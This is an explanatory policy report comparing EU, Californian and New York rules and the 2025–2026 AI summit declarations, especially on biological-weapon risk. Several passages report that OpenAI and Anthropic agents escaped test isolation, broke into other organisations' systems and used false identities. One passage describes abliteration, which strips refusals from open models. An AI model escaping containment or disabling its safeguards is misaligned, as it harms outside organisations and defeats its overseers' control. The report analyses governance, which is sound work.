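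The EU's AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules cover how organisations use AI for particular purposes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

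The office quickly began to use those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers.

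This first big case is about cyberattacks and control, but its outcome also matters for biological weapons. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt whether it covers incidents during tests, which is also when companies normally discover dangerous biological abilities. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have much less control over what a company does with a dangerous model before launch.

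### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California was the first US state to pass a law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law centers on "catastrophic risk", and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of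 its developer or user.

Some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, list help with weapons as an alternative to the 50-casualty threshold, but the statute makes them parts of the same test. A model that helped someone poison one person with a nerve agent would not meet the definition unless the foreseeable harm were far greater.

California legislators also excluded information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This puts the French AI commission's search-engine comparison into law. The commission used that comparison to draw a general conclusion about AI, but California's law applies it to each model, so the answer can change as models improve.

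A large developer has to publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds and safeguards it uses for catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. The Attorney General enforces the law, which sets civil penalties, protects whistleblowers and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

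New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state assembly, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's law, including the idea of catastrophic risk.

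New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Legislators gave up third-party audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines. The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the law goes no further in substance than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls some of its provisions "a marked departure".

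The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI and could still block both laws. Federal law can override state law, a principle known as preemption. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, cites lawyers who expect a constitutional challenge but warn companies not to count on winning it before January 2027, because the New York law stays enforceable in the meantime. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that two large states with matching rules might be better able to resist preemption. California can also let companies follow federal reporting rules instead of its own if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict.

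### One discovery under three sets of rules

Suppose a large American company tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological weapon. The company has made the Seoul commitments and signed the EU code, and it is subject to SB 53.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it have to look for this ability? | Only if it had chosen to cover biological risk | Yes | Yes, as part of assessing catastrophic risk, but it chooses the tests |
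| How much help is too much? | The company sets a threshold | The company sets measurable tiers and adds a safety margin | The company sets a threshold for catastrophic risk |
| Can it release the model? | Not if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Not until it judges the risk acceptable | The law does not forbid it, but the company must follow its own framework |
| What must it tell a government? | Nothing by a fixed date | A full report, by the day of release | A summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months |
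| What must it publish? | Its framework | Summaries, where necessary | Its framework, and a summary of the tests at release |
| What if it breaks the rules? | Bad publicity | Orders, market restrictions or a fine under the AI Act | Civil penalties |

The company would probably add filters, test them and release the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. All three sets of rules would allow this if the filters worked well enough, though the company would need the most evidence of that under the EU code.

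None of the three requires the company to alert an official on the day of the discovery. The AI Office might first see the test results at launch, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report. California officials could learn of them sooner, through the summary on internal use. If the company shelves the model, it does not have to send the AI Office a separate report on that model, though its framework and its reports on earlier models should give some warning of what it expects to build next.

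SB 53 might also not apply to the discovery. "Meaningful help" for a novice may fall short of "expert-level assistance", and the company could argue that a patient person could find the same information online. The EU definition has no expert-level threshold and no exception for information available online.

If someone uses a released model in an attack, the company must report under the EU code within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health. In California, the company must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

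The rules are looser when a company blocks suspected misuse, as Anthropic did in 2026. California's definition of an incident mostly requires actual harm, so a company would probably not have to report such a case there. Under the EU code, a near miss can be a reason to update the report on a model. The European rule is better for biological weapons, because governments would like to learn from failures before anyone succeeds.

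### Whether the rules respond to Paris

Work on the European rules began before the Paris summit, so they did not originate there. The AI Act was law by August 2024, and its timetable already gave the Commission its powers from August 2026. In a statement on the finished code, the chairs wrote that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier, or in about October 2024. They had been working for roughly four months when the summit opened, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out a month after it closed.

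Before SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener sponsored a similar bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. AGORA dates SB 53 to 7 January 2025, five weeks before the summit, but legislators kept rewriting it until September. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly set the limit at 100 deaths or injuries and would have required independent audits from 2030. The final version lowered the limit to 50 and dropped the audit requirement.

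Only the RAISE Act came after the summit. Its sponsors introduced it three weeks later, on 5 March 2025, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Three weeks is little time to draft a bill, and there is no sign that the sponsors wrote it in response to the summit.

The earlier summits are more likely to have had some influence. The European drafters wrote that they had taken "international approaches" into account when they chose the four risks. In SB 53, California legislators noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice but that not all of them reported enough, and they made the frameworks compulsory. The EU and California thus turned voluntary promises into law. Participants at Bletchley Park had left that step to later summits, but the EU and California did not wait for those summits to agree.

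### Cost, enforcement and self-assessment

Hochul objected that the original New York bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Trump administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code of practice, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

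The rules impose real costs on only a few companies. Both state laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports. A fairer complaint is that the code is vague. It uses words like "acceptable" and "appropriate" throughout, so a company may spend a lot on lawyers without knowing what the AI Office will accept. But more specific rules would quickly become outdated, as the tests companies used in 2025 already have.

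Filters can also block the work of legitimate biologists. The European drafters encouraged companies to develop safeguards that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but admitted that this takes more technical effort.

Enforcement may be the bigger weakness. The AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but the 2027 budget is not settled. Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

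Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who had criticised the Paris programme for leaving out the company frameworks, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She told Soares that cyber risks could be a starting point, but that officials should not ignore biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot". There is a real risk of that, because the office is small and its first major case is about hacking. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission defends its approach by saying it prefers a "constructive dialogue" with companies, and it sent its first formal requests within three weeks.

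Another objection is that companies still choose the risk tiers, run most of the tests and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company that makes few commitments therefore has little to comply with. In California, a company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

In the European Union, the AI Office receives a company's evidence and can examine the model itself, so the company has to defend its judgement to a regulator that can overrule it. This is a much better check than the Seoul commitments provided, if the office has biologists who can challenge a developer's reasoning. The US states provide a weaker check because they dropped mandatory audits, though a company that misrepresents its risks or ignores its own framework now breaks the law.

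Two gaps would remain even with perfect enforcement. The code and SB 53 cover general-purpose models, so they probably miss specialised biological tools like Evo 2. The code also calls for companies to withdraw or recall a dangerous model if necessary, but they cannot do this with an open model once people have downloaded it. The code does require safeguards that can withstand deliberate tampering, taking into account how the company distributes the model. If applied strictly, this requirement could prevent a company from openly releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities. Mistral's models would be an obvious test case for the AI Office.

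## What later summits and declarations said

The EU code and the state laws apply only to companies that do business in those places. Governments elsewhere still depended on international agreement, and a year after Paris they met in India for the next AI summit.

### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and over 300 exhibitors took part in a trade exhibition alongside the talks. Nolan's headline gave "a $200 billion boost" the same prominence as the leaders' declaration. Some critics argued that India, like France before it, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event.

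The Indian organisers arranged the programme around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars, each with its own working group. One group dealt with "safe and trusted AI". The others covered skills, science, energy use, social inclusion, access to computing and data, and economic growth. Safety's share of the programme was much the same as in Paris, where it had been part of one theme out of five.

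The full text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not mention chemical or biological weapons, misuse, cyberattacks or loss of control. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. Even the Paris statement named one risk, to information integrity, and commended the earlier summits, but the New Delhi declaration does neither.

The signatories came closest to addressing chemical and biological weapons risk in a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". They recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures", and added that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. Security in an AI system usually means that outsiders cannot tamper with it or steal it, so a chatbot that is secure in this sense could still explain to its user how to grow a pathogen.

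In the same passage, the leaders support a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. This could help a government that has no testing institute, although evaluators keep many of their biological tests private. The commons is voluntary, like everything else the leaders endorsed, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text, which is about two pages long.

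In their passage on science, they wrote only about the benefits of AI for research. They wanted to remove "structural barriers" to AI research infrastructure and took note of a new network of scientific institutions. This was another place where they could have addressed biological risks, for example by saying that some biological tools need access controls or that laboratories should buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

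Two weeks before the Paris summit, Bengio's group published its second report, which again covered biological weapons. Lack of evidence is therefore a poor excuse for the summit's reduced attention to chemical and biological weapons risk.

### Why Britain and the United States endorsed this text

Both countries are on the embassy's list of endorsers, which contains 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agricultural development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a higher total of 91 countries and organisations, probably because others joined later. China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel are also on the embassy's list. Of the six countries that had signed at Bletchley Park but not in Paris, only Turkey is missing from it.

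The New Delhi declaration gave the United States fewer reasons to object. In 2025, the United States had reportedly objected to any mention of existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The declaration mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and it discusses energy mostly in terms of efficiency. It also drops information integrity, which Vance associated with censorship.

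The declaration also reworded the titles of two working groups. "Safe and trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The new wording suits the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, but India may have chosen it for its own reasons.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. The New Delhi declaration has even less on global governance and national security, the two subjects the government had considered inadequately covered in the Paris statement. If those gaps were the real objection in 2025, Britain should have refused again in 2026. Ministers may have stopped expecting summit texts to address severe risks and seen no point in offending India over one. But the endorsement makes security look less like a firm condition for signing, and it strengthens the suspicion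 that the American refusal in Paris had made Britain's much easier.

Judged by its text, then, Paris was no exception. Leaders in New Delhi went further in the same direction, and more countries signed.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

France itself broke the pattern on 9 November 2026, when Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc reports that about 50 people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The meeting produced a declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

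In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with "particular focus on mitigating dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains". They named loss of control in the same sentence. The Dutch government has published the complete text on Government.nl.

No leaders' text from the four summits had explicitly mentioned chemical or biological weapons. Only the ministers in Seoul had, in a full paragraph that tied the risk to existing treaties. The Paris Call refers to the subject only with an acronym and mentions no weapons treaty.

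Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with ten companies and four other organisations, including Bengio's LawZero and SaferAI, and describes the text as open to new endorsements. By the next day, the Dutch list had nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI removed. The drafters were apparently still editing the text too, since the French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results and the Canadian version does not.

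US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the text. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. According to the Dutch list, India and South Korea also did not sign, so only two of the four governments that had hosted a summit signed it.

| Text | Countries | Chemical or biological weapons | Loss of control | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
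| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Biotechnology only | Yes | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | No | No | No | No | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | No | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 | Yes, as "CBRN" | Yes | Signed | No | No |

More specific texts tend to get fewer signatures. China has accepted language on biotechnology but has not signed either text that names these weapons. The table also shows that weapons and loss of control have been added to and dropped from the texts together, although they are different problems.

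### What the signatories promised

The signatories as a whole committed to strict safety standards under national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI test its models would not have to do anything new, and one that refuses outside tests could argue that they were not appropriate. The EU code, which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already signed, is stricter.

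Signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. A standard format would make biological evaluations easier to compare, as GovAI wants. But much of what evaluators learn about pathogens is sensitive, so the repository may contain the least information on the subject where mistakes would kill the most people. Even so, countries without an institute would find it useful to know just whether a model had passed or failed a biological test.

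The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". They did not mention CBRN here, though they had named it a few paragraphs earlier. A foiled attempt to get help with a pathogen could count as a precursor signal, but a company would have to decide that for itself. Governments promised only to strengthen existing reporting arrangements and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company that blocks scientists whose work could support a biological weapon, as Anthropic did in 2026, has no clear new duty to tell anyone.

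Developers accepted a firmer obligation to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. This is a sensible precaution against an AI agent that gets out of control. It does much less to limit misuse, because a company cannot take back an answer that a user has already read.

Developers acknowledged the risk from removing safeguards on open models, "including abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They wanted to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open models for research and innovation, but they chose no remedy. It is still notable that France and Mistral signed, given the French commission's defence of open models in 2024.

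Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, as it would in a pandemic.

The Paris Call's largest omission is the thresholds for severe risk, which have remained unfinished since the Seoul summit. It also sets no deadlines, provides no money and does not mention controls on synthetic DNA. Stanciuc quotes CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that held a side event in 2025, as saying that the declaration lacks teeth.

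### Why France changed its position

The Paris Call lists the earlier work it builds on, including the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, a G7 meeting in Evian and a session of the UN Security Council. The list does not include the 2025 Paris summit or the one in New Delhi. Macron was now citing the company commitments made in Seoul, which his own 2025 summit had kept off its main programme.

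Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot gave the fullest French explanation in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). France had asked the Security Council to discuss AI on 23 September 2026 because of what he called particularly serious accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI models had got around the protections meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code, using false identities. Barrot wrote that such models were "a very real threat" when they acted outside the limits their designers had set, and that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

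Those accidents were examples of the danger for which Bouverot had seen no evidence before the 2025 summit, though they were unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. In the summer of 2026 there was evidence, some of it involving a Franco-American company, and the French government changed its mind.

Soon after, on 14 October, Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. The defence council is the small body in which the president decides on military and security matters. Macron was now treating AI as a national security question, something Pouget had described France as resisting in 2024.

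After the November meeting, Macron wrote that AI involved "real risks" to collective security, but he did not single out weapons. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists his priorities as independent public assessments, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), a report from the Spanish agency EFE, also attributes the meeting to the risks of AI's rapid development.

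"CBRN" probably entered the text as part of the standard list of risks. Drafters building on "existing frameworks" would have found CBRN, loss of control and cyberattacks at the top of the EU code, and biological weapons in nearly every company framework. Britain had also raised the subject a few weeks earlier, with MI5's warning and the new biosecurity laboratory, though it was not among the first-day signatories. Nobody in the French government appears to have revisited the commission's comparison to an online search.

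After AI systems had escaped control, the association with existential fears helped bring weapons back into a leaders' text, whereas MacCarthy had argued that it could reduce support for weapons testing. The drawback is that the text's detailed promises on shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts were plainly written for runaway agents rather than weapons.

French interests also still mattered. When G7 leaders discussed AI in Evian in June, ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) presented European worries about American power as the main theme. Safety rules for OpenAI and Anthropic would also constrain American companies, so concern about accidents and the old wish for a European "third way" were now both reasons to support such rules.

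### Other intergovernmental meetings

Altman attended the Security Council session in New York, while Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely. Barrot called it the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". The council is already connected to chemical and biological misuse through its Resolution 1540, which requires countries to keep such weapons away from non-state groups. However, France said it called the 2026 session because of the escaped models.

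The network of national AI institutes that governments planned in Seoul still exists, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes did. The Paris Call signatories want the network to make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", which would help countries without an institute of their own.

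Diplomats who work on the weapons themselves meet separately from those who discuss AI. France holds the 2026 presidency of the Global Partnership, a G7-led group of countries that pays for projects to secure dangerous materials and keep them from spreading. The group's *Welcome statement from French presidency 2026* says France plans to act on a review by Chatham House, a British think tank, and to recruit new members committed to "CBRN threat reduction". These aims concern weapons policy in general, not AI specifically. Trump's 2025 proposal on the Biological Weapons Convention did not address private misuse of AI.

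### Geneva and the G20 in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028. The Geneva meeting has so far been called the AI Summit, without a word such as "safety", "action" or "impact" to indicate what the host wants from it.

The Geneva summit has much less unfinished work to take up than Paris did. The New Delhi declaration assigns it no task, and the Paris Call neither mentions it nor sets a date for reporting on the common framework. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to take at least part of this work, international AI standards, to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027.

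Members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet in Geneva, so a Swiss organiser who wanted a session on chemical and biological risk would find many of the relevant diplomats already there.
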